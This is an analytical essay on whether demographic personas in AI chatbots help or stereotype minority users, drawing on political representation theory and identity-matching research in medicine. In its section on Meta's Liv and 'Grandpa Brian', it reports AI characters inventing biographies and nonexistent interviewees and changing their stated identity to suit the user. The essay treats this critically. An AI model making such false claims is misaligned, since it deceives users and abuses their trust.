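# Do demographic personas help language models serve minority users, or do they stereotype them?

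## What a demographic persona is and what better help could mean

A demographic persona is a social identity, such as a race, gender, sexuality, religion or disability, that an AI assistant presents as its own. Developers create one with an instruction to the underlying language model ("You are a Black woman") or with design choices such as a name and a picture. The persona is meant to give people from minority groups better help from an assistant that appears to be one of them, but it may present a stereotype of their group instead.

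A 42-year-old Black woman might ask a chatbot whether she should have a mammogram. A default assistant might state the age at which screening starts, list a few risk factors and offer to explain how to book. If the developer has told the same model that it is a Black woman, the model might give the same facts in a warmer voice. It might use "we" for Black women, or describe having a mammogram it never had. It might also add a fact, such as the higher death rate from breast cancer among Black women, or omit one. Whether the persona helps her depends on how it changes the model's replies and on what counts as better help.

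### How a model comes to speak as a character

In pretraining, the first phase of training, a language model learns to predict how text continues, and the result is called a base model. The training text comes from many writers, and to continue an argument on a web forum the model has to predict how each participant would write. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way "personas."

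Developers then train the model further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting it so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. This phase, called post-training, produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training refines one of the many characters that the base model could already simulate. *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares this Assistant to Hamlet, whose psychology we can sensibly discuss even though he is not real.

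*The persona selection model* formally states the idea in terms of probability. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over possible characters. Each post-training example is evidence that raises the probability of characters who would probably have given the rewarded reply and lowers that of characters who would have answered differently. The result is still a distribution, and information in the conversation narrows it further.

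"You are a Black woman" is information of this kind. It specifies race and gender but not age, job, education, temperament or opinions, so the model has to fill those in from what its training text associates with Black women. That text includes Black women's writing about their own lives and other people's writing about them. If the persona selection model is right, the persona gets both useful knowledge and stereotypes from these associations, though Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

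In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default character inside three models with openly available weights (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They prepared instructions for 275 roles, had each model answer the same 240 questions in every role, and averaged the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while writing) over the replies to get a vector for each role. These vectors differ most along a direction that runs from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and the default Assistant is almost at the consultants' end. The "Assistant Axis" is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the role vectors.

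Shifting a model's activations along the axis also changes how it plays a role. Without intervention, the models tended to mix the role with their usual identity. In the role of a lawyer, for example, they offered legal advice but still introduced themselves as language models. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations away from the Assistant end, the models more often took on the role completely. Qwen, in the role of an economist, gave São Paulo as its birthplace. The models also drifted away from the default without any role instruction when users disclosed emotional distress. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its usual character. The work explains how an instruction can move a model off its default, but its roles are mostly occupations, temperaments and creatures, so it leaves open how far a race or a sexuality would move it.

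Some research on personas uses base models and some uses instruction-tuned ones. Much of what researchers find in base models seems to carry over to instruction-tuned ones. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits extracted early in pretraining still steered the finished model. But post-training can change the relative sizes of persona effects. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the log odds between two answers shift when one attribute of the persona changes, before and after post-training. In one model, OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened most of these effects and weakened the effect of gender. A base model is therefore a fair guide to which associations exist, though it poorly predicts how strongly an assistant will express them.

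### Three uses of an identity in a prompt

Work on "personas" covers three practices, and only one of them gives the assistant an identity. Meta did this in 2023 with Liv, an AI profile on Instagram and Facebook that introduced itself as a "proud Black queer momma of two". Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, cite Liv as an example of a race-coded persona, a character to which a prompt or profile assigns a race. The system in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) creates assistant identities automatically. It collects the user's concerns and traits in a short preliminary chat, then generates five personas that share the user's main concern but differ in details such as age or profession.

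A developer can instead give the model a user profile, such as "The user is a Black woman of 42". The model then keeps its default character but may adjust the content of its answers. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes role-playing, in which the persona belongs to the model, from personalization, in which it belongs to the user. A third option, close to the user profile, is to build an assistant for a whole community. Black technologists designed ChatBlackGPT to give culturally relevant answers to Black users, and *Exploring Culturally Informed AI Assistants* (Egede, Al Haque and colleagues, 2025) compares it with ChatGPT. A traveller who wants to avoid a "sundown town", a place that historically forced racial minorities to leave by sunset, needs an assistant to use this history in its answers, which it can do without claiming to be Black.

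In the remaining practice, researchers ask a model to stand in for a survey respondent, or for an annotator who labels texts as, say, offensive or harmless, so no user needs help. The prompt in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) begins "Please answer all questions as if you are" and then describes a member of a subgroup. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) uses "Speak from the perspective of", followed by an identity such as "a Black woman". A good output here is realistic, even where a real respondent would be wrong.

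The confusion is understandable because the same words, "You are a Black woman," may precede a survey question about gun laws or a patient's question about mammograms. Careful studies vary each element separately. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) crosses the user's stated identity, the user's stated opinion and the model's political persona in eight conditions, so researchers can see which element changed the answer. Studies of identity matching, which pairs a person with a helper who shares or appears to share their identity, need the same care. If only Black women try a Black persona and they like it, the reason may be a friendlier script that everyone would have liked. To isolate the effect of the match, a study also needs users who do not share the persona's identity.

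A finding about one practice applies only partly to the others. A study of simulated respondents can reveal what a model associates with a group. If the model returns to the same few themes whenever it describes itself as a Black woman, an assistant given the same instruction could draw on those themes too. But the study cannot show that the assistant's advice gets worse, since a model might describe itself in clichés and still give the correct screening age. Nor does accurate simulation show that the advice would be good. If many women in some group hold a mistaken belief about mammograms, an accurate simulated respondent would repeat the belief, which a good assistant should correct.

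Research on user profiles shows how a model treats users it identifies as members of a group, including whether it changes or withholds information. It doesn't cover what happens when the assistant itself claims to be a member. Experiments in which people interact with a persona do address this, but when the chatbot follows a fixed script, they measure how people react to the persona's presentation and don't test what a model would have written on its own.

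Zhou and colleagues describe persona effects as "predictable without being portable". Patterns they learned from one model added little to predictions about another. Rewording the prompt also often made the patterns less useful, though changing the examples or the country frequently did not. Even within one practice, then, a result is best read as applying only to the model and phrasing tested until someone repeats it with others.

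### How an identity reaches the model and the user

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed the prompts in 47 papers and found three common ways to signal a persona's demographic group. A prompt can use a label ("a Hispanic woman"), a category with a value ("a person of gender 'female'") or a name ("Ms. Hernandez"). A name signals the group only by association, and it may also suggest an age, region or class. Separately, the prompt can assign the role directly ("You are"), describe someone in the third person ("Think of") or present an interview in which the interviewee states a race and gender. Combining the two sets of options gives nine types of prompt, and the choice among them affects what the model writes.

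Cues outside the prompt can also suggest an identity without stating it. They include a picture, a synthetic voice, or a sociolect, which is a way of speaking that people associate with a social group, such as African American English or queer slang. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024), a paper on text-to-speech software, describes ANACAONA, a chatbot that gave information about the Amerindians of the Caribbean and appeared as a modern-looking young woman. Critics questioned whether she was a legitimate representative of that culture. The paper also mentions the scholar Marino's argument that ELIZA, the first chatbot, already had the cues of a standard middle-class, heterosexual speaker. A default assistant may likewise seem to some users to have an identity, even though nobody assigned it one.

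These cues also differ in who receives them. A label in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, goes to the model, and the user may never see it. A portrait beside the chat window is shown to the user and doesn't change the model's text. This is why the breast cancer screening chatbot in *A randomized factorial experiment* (Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues, 2026) could present the same facts with a Black woman persona named Ebony or with no persona. If a label changes the answers, it does so through the model's associations, whereas a portrait that changes users' trust while the text stays the same does so through the users' own reactions.

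### Four measures of better help

Better help could mean a more accurate answer, which for a question about mammograms would be judged against a medical guideline. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel, recommends in its *Final Recommendation Statement* (2024) that women at average risk have a mammogram every other year from age 40 to 74. The advice does not cover women with certain genetic variants or a history of high-dose radiation to the chest at a young age. The recommended starting age is the same for Black women, although they are about 40 percent more likely to die of breast cancer than White women, and the panel calls for research on whether a different schedule would help them. An accurate reply to the woman of 42 would therefore say that she is due, ask about the exceptions and mention Black women's higher risk of dying from the disease. If a persona led the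 model to tell her that she should have started at 35 because she is Black, the reply would depart from the guideline, even if its tone was caring.

Guidelines disagree, though, about when to start mammograms. *When should you get a mammogram?* (Neergaard, 2026) reports that some health groups recommend starting at 40 or 45 and that another recently chose 50. At 42, the woman is due for screening if the starting age is 40 but eight years early if it is 50, so researchers have to specify which guideline they are using before they can mark an answer wrong.

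Researchers measure fidelity to the group's views separately, by comparing the model's distribution of answers with the distribution among real members of the group. Lutz and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. A lower number means a closer match. Suppose a question has three ordered answers spaced one unit apart, and the group splits 50, 30 and 20 percent while the model splits 70, 20 and 10. The cumulative shares differ by 0.2 after the first answer and by 0.1 after the second, so the distance is their sum, 0.3.

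A convincing character does not prove such a match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a plausible synthetic persona is not equivalent to a sampled respondent, and that generating many personas does not reveal how common each one is in the population. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) adds that a model's adherence to individual personas can diverge from its fidelity to the population as a whole. A strong reaction to the identity in the prompt is not proof either, since it may be in the wrong direction. Fidelity has limited value for the woman's question anyway, but it would matter more if she asked how other Black women feel about screening.

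Users' trust and satisfaction are easier to measure, usually with a questionnaire after a short exchange. They matter because an accurate answer doesn't help someone who ignores it. But stated trust differs from reliance, which is how often a user accepts the assistant's suggestions. Users can trust or rely on a wrong answer, and a persona that raises trust then makes the error more harmful. Satisfaction also leaves out effects on anyone but the user. Wang and colleagues want designers of AI companions to look beyond satisfaction because a user may enjoy a portrayal that harms the community it depicts.

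The last category is real outcomes, such as booking an appointment or attending a screening. These are closest to what the woman needs but hardest to observe. Langevin and colleagues, for instance, could not directly assess scheduling, so they asked about trust and intention to use the chatbot. Attendance is also only one step. According to USPSTF, 84.5 percent of Black women reported a mammogram in the past two years in 2020 data, compared with 78 percent of all women. Yet Black women die of breast cancer at the highest rate, partly because diagnosis and treatment after screening are delayed or inadequate. An assistant could persuade the 42-year-old woman to book and attend a screening, but she would gain little if her clinic failed to follow up on an abnormal image.

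## Why a shared identity might matter, according to representation theory

Political theorists have long disputed whether Black citizens need Black legislators and whether women need female legislators. The same doubt applies to demographic personas, because a helper who resembles someone may or may not serve them well.

### Pitkin's four views

Most of the modern debate starts from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). For Pitkin, to represent is to "make present again". She compares theories of representation to flash-bulb photographs of one complicated structure in a dark enclosure, each taken from a different angle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes the four views she distinguished.

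On the formalistic view, a senator represents her state because she won the election and voters can remove her, however she behaves in between. Descriptive representation depends on how closely she resembles her constituents in appearance, interests or experience. Symbolic representation depends on what she means to them, and its test is whether they accept her. Substantive representation is what she does for them, and its test is whether her actions serve their interests.

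How well a Black woman persona represents the 42-year-old woman it advises about mammograms depends on the kind of representation. It has little formalistic standing if the developer chose it for her and she can sanction it only by no longer using it. Its descriptive resemblance to her is in what it says about itself. It may have symbolic value if she accepts it as one of her own, and it represents her substantively only if the advice is good for her.

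Pitkin thought that a representative's resemblance to voters was a poor guide to how she would act. A legislature that perfectly resembled the electorate might still do nothing for it, and Pitkin saw "no room" for leadership or initiative in the idea of descriptive representation. She also thought the idea conflicted with accountability, since voters can hold a representative to account for what she does but hardly for what she is. Iris Marion Young, who was far more sympathetic to group representation, agreed that similarity "says nothing about what the representative does".

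### Mansbridge's contingent "yes"

Mansbridge (1999) answers the title question of *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* with a "contingent yes". She accepts that a group's substantive interests come first, so if an outsider would serve the group better than a member, she counts that as a major argument against choosing the member. But she finds four contexts in which representatives who resemble the group can do something that outsiders find hard. Resemblance includes shared experience as well as visible traits. A legislator with a background in farming is to that degree a descriptive representative of farmers, and skin colour matters to voters largely as a visible sign that a legislator has lived a life like theirs.

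One such context is mistrust. A history of domination tends to make the dominant group inattentive and the subordinate group wary, so the two communicate badly. People with similar experiences can read each other's signals and talk in shorthand. Mansbridge cites data from Claudine Gay showing that Black constituents were more likely to contact their representative if the representative was Black. Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study for women and found no such difference. Mansbridge suggests that the communication gap may be smaller between men and women than between races.

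Mansbridge's own example is the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposal to put equality of the sexes into the US Constitution. Senator Birch Bayh, its leading sympathizer, suggested wording modelled on the Fourteenth Amendment. The activists distrusted him, partly because his young male staffer reportedly called them "hysterical", and they rejected the wording as too weak. Mansbridge thinks Bayh's wording would have removed an uncertainty that later helped to defeat the amendment, and that a woman senator might have persuaded the activists to adopt it. Nobody can check this counterfactual, but it illustrates how mistrust could harm a group even when its representative is on its side.

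Resemblance also improves legislators' deliberation when interests are "uncrystallized", meaning an issue is so new that parties have no position on it and candidates have made no promises. Voters then do best with someone who will react as they would. In 1993, for example, Senator Jesse Helms added an amendment to an unrelated bill to renew a design patent that featured the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black senator, noticed it and argued so forcefully that enough colleagues changed their votes to defeat it. She had almost certainly never mentioned the issue in her campaign. Mansbridge attributes her reaction to a sensibility she gained from experience, and thinks even the most progressive White senator would have been less likely to notice the amendment.

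Easier communication and better thinking both improve substantive representation, but Mansbridge's remaining contexts involve a different kind of benefit. Where a society has treated a group as unfit to rule, having members in office changes what it means to belong to that group. Mansbridge compares this to the growth of women's sports. Americans once saw being unathletic as part of being female, and women's sports changed that for all women, including those who never play. She cares about role models for the group itself, but more about how the change affects the perceptions of advantaged groups, who are often more numerous and more powerful.

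Finally, if a group sees the government as illegitimate because of past discrimination, its members may feel that they were present for a decision when people like them took part in it. They may then accept the decision more readily, even if it went against them.

### Objections, costs and a reassessment

Mansbridge argues that the political theorist J. Roland Pennock confused two forms of representation by shared identity when he dismissed the idea with the remark that "no one would argue that morons should be represented by morons." In microcosmic representation, the entire assembly is a sample of the population, as if chosen by lottery, and it would probably contain less talent than an elected one. Selective representation only raises the share of particular groups that some obstacle has kept below the level chance would produce. If the obstacle has nothing to do with ability, removing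 it causes almost no loss of talent.

Selection requires someone to decide which groups qualify. The critics James Morone and Theodore Marmor asked whether left-handers and redheads should have representatives too. Mansbridge answers that it depends on the decision. Left-handers should have a voice in a discussion of surgical instruments because they know something relevant. When legislators are only voting on a conflict of interests, a right-handed legislator who fears losing left-handers' support can represent them adequately. By the same reasoning, being Black is relevant to a question about the risk of dying from breast cancer but probably not to one about a clinic's opening hours.

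One representative is seldom enough for a group, because its members disagree with each other. Mansbridge argues that Black Americans had richer representation with both William Gray and George Crockett in Congress than they would have had with only one of them. Gray declined to support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget, while Crockett condemned the State Department for denying Yasser Arafat a visa. A chatbot with only one Black persona doesn't give its users a second Black voice that might disagree with it.

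Mansbridge worries most about essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share an essential identity that nobody else can have. If only women can represent women, it seems to follow that any woman can represent all of them. Young similarly objected that a Latino representative may speak for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. She concluded that a representative should never be treated as a substitute for the people represented. Mansbridge would justify descriptive representation by a group's history rather than its nature. She would ask whether the group has fewer seats than chance predicts, whether its members consider themselves able to represent themselves, and whether dominant groups ever deliberately kept them out. Because the case for special measures ends once the barriers are gone, she prefers arrangements that are easy to change to permanent quotas.

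Carol Swain concluded from her research on Black members of Congress that more Black faces in office would not necessarily bring more representation of Black people's tangible interests. One congressman told her that his voters' "shameless loyalty" meant that nobody scrutinized his performance. Mansbridge accepts that this is a real drawback, because resemblance can lull voters into thinking that someone is looking after them. She expects the danger to shrink as more Black candidates compete and voters can compare them. As a sign of this, she notes that the Congressional Black Caucus and the civil rights organization NAACP opposed the Supreme Court nomination of Clarence Thomas, a Black judge.

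In *"A Contingent 'Yes'" Revisited* (2023), Mansbridge still finds the four contexts relevant in most cases. She has become much more favourable to some kinds of quotas outside the United States, after research showed that gender quotas can gain acceptance and give women more influence. She concedes that she paid too little attention to situations where only power can counter power, and agrees that a treaty guaranteeing an Indigenous people its own representatives should prevail whatever the context. She also accepts the political scientist Katherine Tate's point that Black constituents feel better represented by Black representatives but don't come to trust the wider system more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mansbridge still does not say how anyone would know that trust has grown enough, or that interests have become clear enough, for a group to stop needing its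 own representatives.

### From legislators to officials

An assistant that answers a question about mammograms does a job closer to a nurse's or a benefits clerk's than a senator's. Scholars of public administration have extended the theory to such jobs under the name "representative bureaucracy". *The Behavioral Foundations of Representative Bureaucracy* (Webeck and Lee, 2022) explains its two components. Representation is passive when an organization's staff mirrors the population it serves, and active when officials use their discretion to advance a group's interests.

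Representation theory holds that an official's demographic background shapes her upbringing, which shapes her values and, in turn, her decisions. A loan officer from a Black farming family, for instance, might have seen neighbours fail to get credit, come to value fair access to it, and look harder for ways to approve Black applicants. Webeck and Lee find that researchers have mostly measured officials' backgrounds and decisions, and assumed the role of upbringing and values. The evidence that a more representative staff produces better results for minority clients is mixed, although some studies find benefits, for example when teachers share their students' demographic background.

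Sally Selden's study of a federal rural housing loan programme suggests that whether officials saw it as their role to serve minority interests affected their decisions about minority applicants more than their own race did. In later research on the same programme, Selden and Jessica Sowa found that officials who believed they had wide discretion tended to award loans to minority applicants, whatever their own race.

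A persona gives the model the first link of the chain, a demographic label, but associations from the training text take the place of an upbringing. Selden's result suggests a different instruction, which would tell the model to serve Black patients well without telling it to be Black. Her evidence comes from human officials, so whether this instruction would work better on a model would need to be tested separately.

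Officials can also affect people without making different decisions, which is called symbolic representation. *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence* (Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey, 2022) reviews research in which Black citizens rated a police department more highly when it had more Black officers, even if it had more complaints of misconduct and performed worse. Swain's worry about loyalty without scrutiny therefore applies to public services as well as to Congress.

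In an experiment, Gaozhao and colleagues asked people to choose between two reviewers to check welfare applications. The reviewers were human officials or AI systems with randomly varied attributes. Participants of all races generally preferred a Black woman with five to six years of training. When no Black official was available, Black participants showed no clear preference between AI and officials of other races. Participants also expected AI to be more efficient but less able to apply equity. According to Gaozhao and colleagues, an earlier study of policing, Miller and Keiser's *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making* (2021), found that communities with a hostile relationship to the police preferred simple automation.

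If many Black users already regard a plain AI system as no worse than an official of another race, a Black persona has to improve on that system, which is harder than improving on an official they distrust. Participants' preference for a Black woman official also may not extend to software, because they may have valued her life experience, which software lacks.

### What remains without shared experience

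Mansbridge uses the term "pseudo-description" for a representative's imitation of a group they don't belong to. Her example is President Gerald Ford, who tried and failed to eat a tamale in Texas to show Mexican American voters that he was like them. Political scientist Samuel Popkin defends voters who pay attention to such signs. He argues that knowing a group's food is an easy test of whether a candidate can relate to its problems, and that the test is useful as long as the sign matches the candidate's behaviour.

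A person's accent, vocabulary and ties to a church are fair evidence of their experience because these take years to acquire. The instruction "You are a Black woman" can give a model the vocabulary at once, so the same signs are much weaker evidence when they come from a model. A user who relies on them as she would with a person may overestimate the assistant's knowledge or how far it will act in her interests.

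The persona could still make communication easier when a user is mistrustful. Suppose the 42-year-old woman expects doctors to brush her off. If a Black persona makes her willing to mention a lump, the assistant can tell her that she needs an examination and not just a routine screening. This benefit depends on how she feels, so the model doesn't need a past to provide it. But a Black congresswoman has her own stake in the issue and can defy her party, whereas a developer decides what a persona will say. If the woman distrusts her hospital, giving its chatbot a Black persona doesn't change who designed it or who keeps the transcript.

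A second possible benefit is knowledge. Mansbridge allows that right-handers can learn much about left-handers through reading, conversation and living with them. In her 2023 article, she adds that scholars learn about groups to which they do not belong from members' writing, from friendship and from hard work in political coalitions. A language model is trained on far more of this writing than any person could read. Long before 1993, people had written about what the Confederate flag means to Black Americans, and a model trained on this writing might have flagged Helms's amendment if someone had asked it to check the bill.

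Written accounts help less with problems that nobody has described yet. Mansbridge thinks second-hand accounts of experience often fall short when interests are uncrystallized. A legislator can consult her own reaction to something new, while a model has to rely on what people have written or what the user tells it. If Black women at one clinic began to have trouble with a new booking system, a Black woman on the staff might notice before anyone complained, but a model would need someone to report the trouble. A model's existing knowledge also comes from its training, not from the persona. Telling the model to be a Black woman may lead it to use more of that knowledge, but so might telling it that the user is one.

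The effect on a group's social standing is harder for a persona to reproduce. Women in a legislature change ideas about who can rule because they hold power there. Giving a model the persona of a Black woman does not put a Black woman in authority, and a company can do it without hiring any Black women. A persona that portrays a competent Black doctor might still weaken some people's prejudice, but a clumsy portrayal might strengthen it.

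The most serious problem is legitimacy. In Mansbridge's account, people feel present in a decision because someone like them took part in it. A persona can produce that feeling even though nobody from the group had any say in how the assistant works. Mansbridge counted this false reassurance as a drawback, but she expected rival candidates to reduce it, and a persona faces none.

### Acting for a user and portraying her group

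A model can help one user well but treat her group badly, or the reverse, and a distinction from political philosophy explains how. In *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, Fossen separates two meanings of "represent". A lawyer represents her client before the court by acting for him. In her closing statement, she also represents him as an innocent bystander, which is a way of portraying him. She might do one well and the other badly. Acting for someone relates two things (x represents y), while portrayal relates three (x represents y as z).

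Suppose the assistant tells the woman, "We Black women always put everyone else first, so book your mammogram today." By saying "we", the assistant claims the right to speak as one of the group. It also portrays Black women as self-sacrificing, and it acts for the user by giving her advice. Fossen analyses a spokesman for pensioners in the same way and points out that an opponent can challenge each part separately. Here the advice fits the screening guideline, the portrayal is a stereotype, and the claim to membership is false. A study that checks only the advice, or only for stereotypes, would miss part of what the assistant got right or wrong.

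An assistant without a persona still portrays its user to some extent. Fossen grants that acting for people plausibly implies something about their interests. If a default assistant starts its answer with the price of a mammogram, it treats the user as someone who worries about money. But it doesn't claim to belong to her group, so its guesses about her don't carry the authority of a fellow member.

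### Liv and the charge of digital blackface

Meta nevertheless claimed group membership for an AI character when it presented Liv, an Instagram and Facebook account, as a Black queer mother. Users discovered the account around the New Year of 2025, after a Meta executive told the *Financial Times* that the company expected AI characters to have profiles much as people do. *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies* (Morrow, 2025) describes a profile with the words "truth-teller" in its biography and pictures of Liv's "children" playing at the beach. The profile also carried the label "AI managed by Meta", and the pictures had small watermarks identifying them as AI-generated.

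Karen Attiah, a Black *Washington Post* columnist, questioned Meta's chatbot Liv and posted its answers. In the NPR interview *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'* (2025), she recalled asking how it celebrated its African American heritage. The reply mentioned Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and a mother famous for her fried chicken and collard greens. Attiah found this stereotypical and compared it to a greeting card. She calls Liv an example of "digital blackface", after the stage tradition in which White performers made themselves up as caricatures of Black people.

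The background the chatbot gave itself also changed with the user. Attiah heard about a Black father from Georgia and a mother with Polish and Irish roots, while a White friend heard about an Italian American family. When Attiah asked about the difference, its reply was that talking to her had "made me claim my actual identity", as Ma (2025) reports in *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them*. Meta removed the account during her conversation with it, along with others like it. A spokeswoman called the accounts an early experiment and said Meta removed them because of a bug that kept people from blocking them.

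Many reports repeated Liv's statement that its creators were ten White men, one White woman and one Asian man. This is poor evidence about Meta's staff, because a language model doesn't normally have information about who built it. Attiah herself said that she could not take Liv's answers at face value. Morrow reported that another Meta character, "Grandpa Brian", a supposed Black retiree from Harlem, attributed its personality to interviews with 100 retirees, conducted through a charity that turned out not to exist. When she pressed it, the chatbot gave a new account of its makers. Its claims that Meta's motives were manipulative are just as doubtful. The transcripts do show that the characters made false claims and that Liv's identity was unstable.

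Meta's label limited the deception, since anyone who read it knew that Liv had no children. But they could not tell from the label that Brian's 100 retirees were imaginary, because an AI character could draw on real interviews with Black elders. That invention is more serious than a made-up birthplace because it gives users a reason to trust the character as a representative of real people. False testimony is a similar problem in medical advice. If a persona tells the 42-year-old woman that its own mammogram hardly hurt, she may treat this as evidence of how hers will feel, even though she knows that software has no body.

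### Whether a more accurate persona would be enough

*From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) argues that accuracy should not be the final test of a persona, which it describes as an "interactive stand-in" for members of a group. It holds that the deeper problem with a harmful depiction is injustice, not error, so a consistent biography and fewer clichés would not necessarily have fixed Liv. The paper's standard is the philosopher Nancy Fraser's "parity of participation", which requires that society let all adults deal with one another as peers. By this standard, a depiction is unjust if it contributes to a pattern that denies some people this standing.

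They give three reasons why accuracy falls short of this standard. First, an accurate picture can reinforce an inequality, as when an image search for "doctor" returned mostly men at a time when most doctors were men. Second, it is unclear who has the authority to decide what represents a group accurately. Third, groups change, overlap and disagree internally, so any fixed description favours some members' version over others'. The fried chicken in Liv's answer, for example, was not exactly false, since plenty of Black American families do serve it. The objection is that a company used a worn stereotype to mark a character as Black.

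An assistant without a persona can also fall short of Fraser's standard. She thinks institutions can deny people equal standing by "burdening them with excessive ascribed 'difference'" or by ignoring what is distinctive about them. A persona that brings race into every answer risks the first, while a default assistant that never mentions Black women's higher death rate from breast cancer risks the second. Engelmann and Susser also accept that inaccuracy can be a useful warning sign, and their argument concerns portrayals of groups, so it gives no reason to worry less about medical errors.

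Their position is weak in practice because it gives developers no procedure to follow. They say that the public must debate what counts as just recognition and that no metric can settle it. This may well be true, but a developer who has to write a system prompt this week cannot wait for the debate to end. The replies to the honesty and appropriation objections are more specific, but each deals with only part of the problem.

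With open fiction, the assistant states clearly that it is an AI playing a character, so its biography is no more a lie than an actor's lines. This works best when the fiction is confined to the character, and poorly when the assistant uses invented experience to support real advice. It also doesn't answer the appropriation objection, since audiences knew that blackface performers were acting. Attiah also worries that people who struggle with being Black or queer might become attached to a character that ends up telling them it should not itself exist.

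Letting users choose the persona addresses a different complaint. A woman who selects a Black persona from a menu has authorized it, roughly in Pitkin's formalistic sense, and can dismiss it when it annoys her. This is much more defensible than an assistant that guesses her race and changes its identity to match, as Liv seemed to do. It also suits Mansbridge's preference for flexible arrangements, because the user can turn the persona on for one question and off for the next. But her consent doesn't give the developer other Black women's permission to portray them in a particular way, and a menu open to everyone also lets people outside the group choose the character.

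Community authorship comes closest to supplying what a persona lacks. If Black women write the material, decide what the assistant should say and can have it changed, the design draws on real experience and they can answer for the result. Engelmann and Susser support this kind of participation but warn that it ranges from tokenism to real influence. The company usually still decides whom to invite, what they may discuss and whether their input changes the model. Common training methods also average participants' judgments into a single score, so a disagreement among Black women could disappear even if all of them took part. Mansbridge saw a similar problem in feminist organizations whose talk of "sisterhood" mostly reflected the concerns of White middle-class members.

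Attiah is not convinced that more Black creators making better Black bots are the answer, and says she would prefer humans. Developers who still choose to have community members write a bot would need a separate reason to give it a persona, because those writers could give the same knowledge to an assistant that never claims to be a Black woman, as the designers of some community chatbots have done. The strongest remaining reason is that claiming a shared identity might help a wary user speak openly and act on good advice.

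## What identity matching does between people

The idea that a shared identity helps wary people speak openly and act on advice comes mostly from research on human helpers. Doctors, teachers and therapists sometimes get better results with people of their own race, but the size of the effect varies and its cause is often unclear. The cause matters for personas because software could copy only some of what a matched helper does.

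### Black men and their doctors in Oakland

*Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (Alsan, Garrick and Graziani, 2019) reports an experiment that randomly assigned Black men in Oakland, California, to Black or non-Black doctors in the fall and winter of 2017–2018. The researchers recruited the men at barbershops and flea markets and paid them $50 to attend a free Saturday clinic. All 14 doctors were men. Six were Black and the others were White or Asian American. The 637 patients who completed the study tended to be poorer and in worse health than the men who signed up but didn't attend.

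Before meeting his doctor, each man saw only the doctor's photograph on a tablet, with a surname and a standard sentence about the doctor's training. He chose in private which of four screening tests he wanted and whether he wanted a flu shot, which some men would receive $5 or $10 for getting. The doctor then encouraged him in person to accept all four tests and the shot, and he could change his choices. This design separates the men's reaction to a doctor's race from the effect of talking to the doctor.

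When the men had seen only a photograph of their doctor, the doctor's race made no detectable difference. After the meeting, men with Black doctors were more likely to accept each service, and the evidence for this gap was strongest for services that required blood or an injection.

| Service | Accepted with a non-Black doctor | Increase with a Black doctor | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 72% | 11 points | 0.25 |
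| Body mass index | 60% | 16 points | 0.22 |
| Diabetes test | 42% | 20 points | 0.04 |
| Cholesterol test | 36% | 26 points | 0.02 |
| Flu shot | 18% (without payment) | 10 points | 0.05 |

The p-values account for the small number of doctors, since one unusually persuasive doctor could create a gap by himself. Alsan and colleagues took all 3,003 ways to pick six doctors out of 14 and recalculated the gap as if each six had been the Black doctors. Only about 2 percent of these groupings gave a gap as large as the real one for cholesterol, but about 25 percent did for blood pressure. The evidence is good for the invasive services and weak for the others. When the researchers left out the most successful Black doctor and the least successful non-Black one, a gap of about 11 points remained.

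Alsan and colleagues think better communication explains the result. Among men with non-Black doctors, 35 percent brought up matters unrelated to the tests. The share was 10 points higher among men with Black doctors, though this estimate is too imprecise to prove much. One patient credited his Black doctor with talking him into a flu shot and discussing conspiracy theories with him. Trust probably contributed too. The effect on invasive tests was 14 points larger among the 50 men who did "not at all" trust doctors to make decisions for them than among those who trusted doctors completely. Mansbridge's argument about mistrust predicts this pattern.

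Other explanations fit less well. The Black doctors don't seem to have been more persuasive with everyone, because the 12 patients of other backgrounds who came to the clinic accepted fewer invasive services from them than from the other doctors. That group is tiny, but the two sets of doctors also had similar experience and did about equally well on medical exam questions. Black doctors spent four minutes longer with each man, mostly because the extra tests took time. The two sets of doctors also seemed to make similar decisions about who needed a test, because the men they tested had similar results. Knowledge gained from treating Black men is harder to rule out. More of the Black doctors treated Black men regularly, and although this experience explained little of the difference between doctors, 14 doctors are too few to settle the question.

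The men's satisfaction did not reflect any of this. The men rated both groups of doctors at about 4.8 out of 5, and 99 percent would have recommended their doctor to a friend. From these answers alone, matching would have appeared to do nothing. Studies of personas often rely on similar questions, so they could miss a real effect on behaviour.

The photograph stage is the part of the Oakland study most similar to showing a portrait beside a chat window. It suggests that a Black face alone doesn't make Black men accept more care, but the estimate is imprecise. For the four tests combined, the gap was 2.7 points with a standard error of 4, so the data are compatible with an effect of up to about 10 points. The men also knew that they were about to meet the doctor and could decide then.

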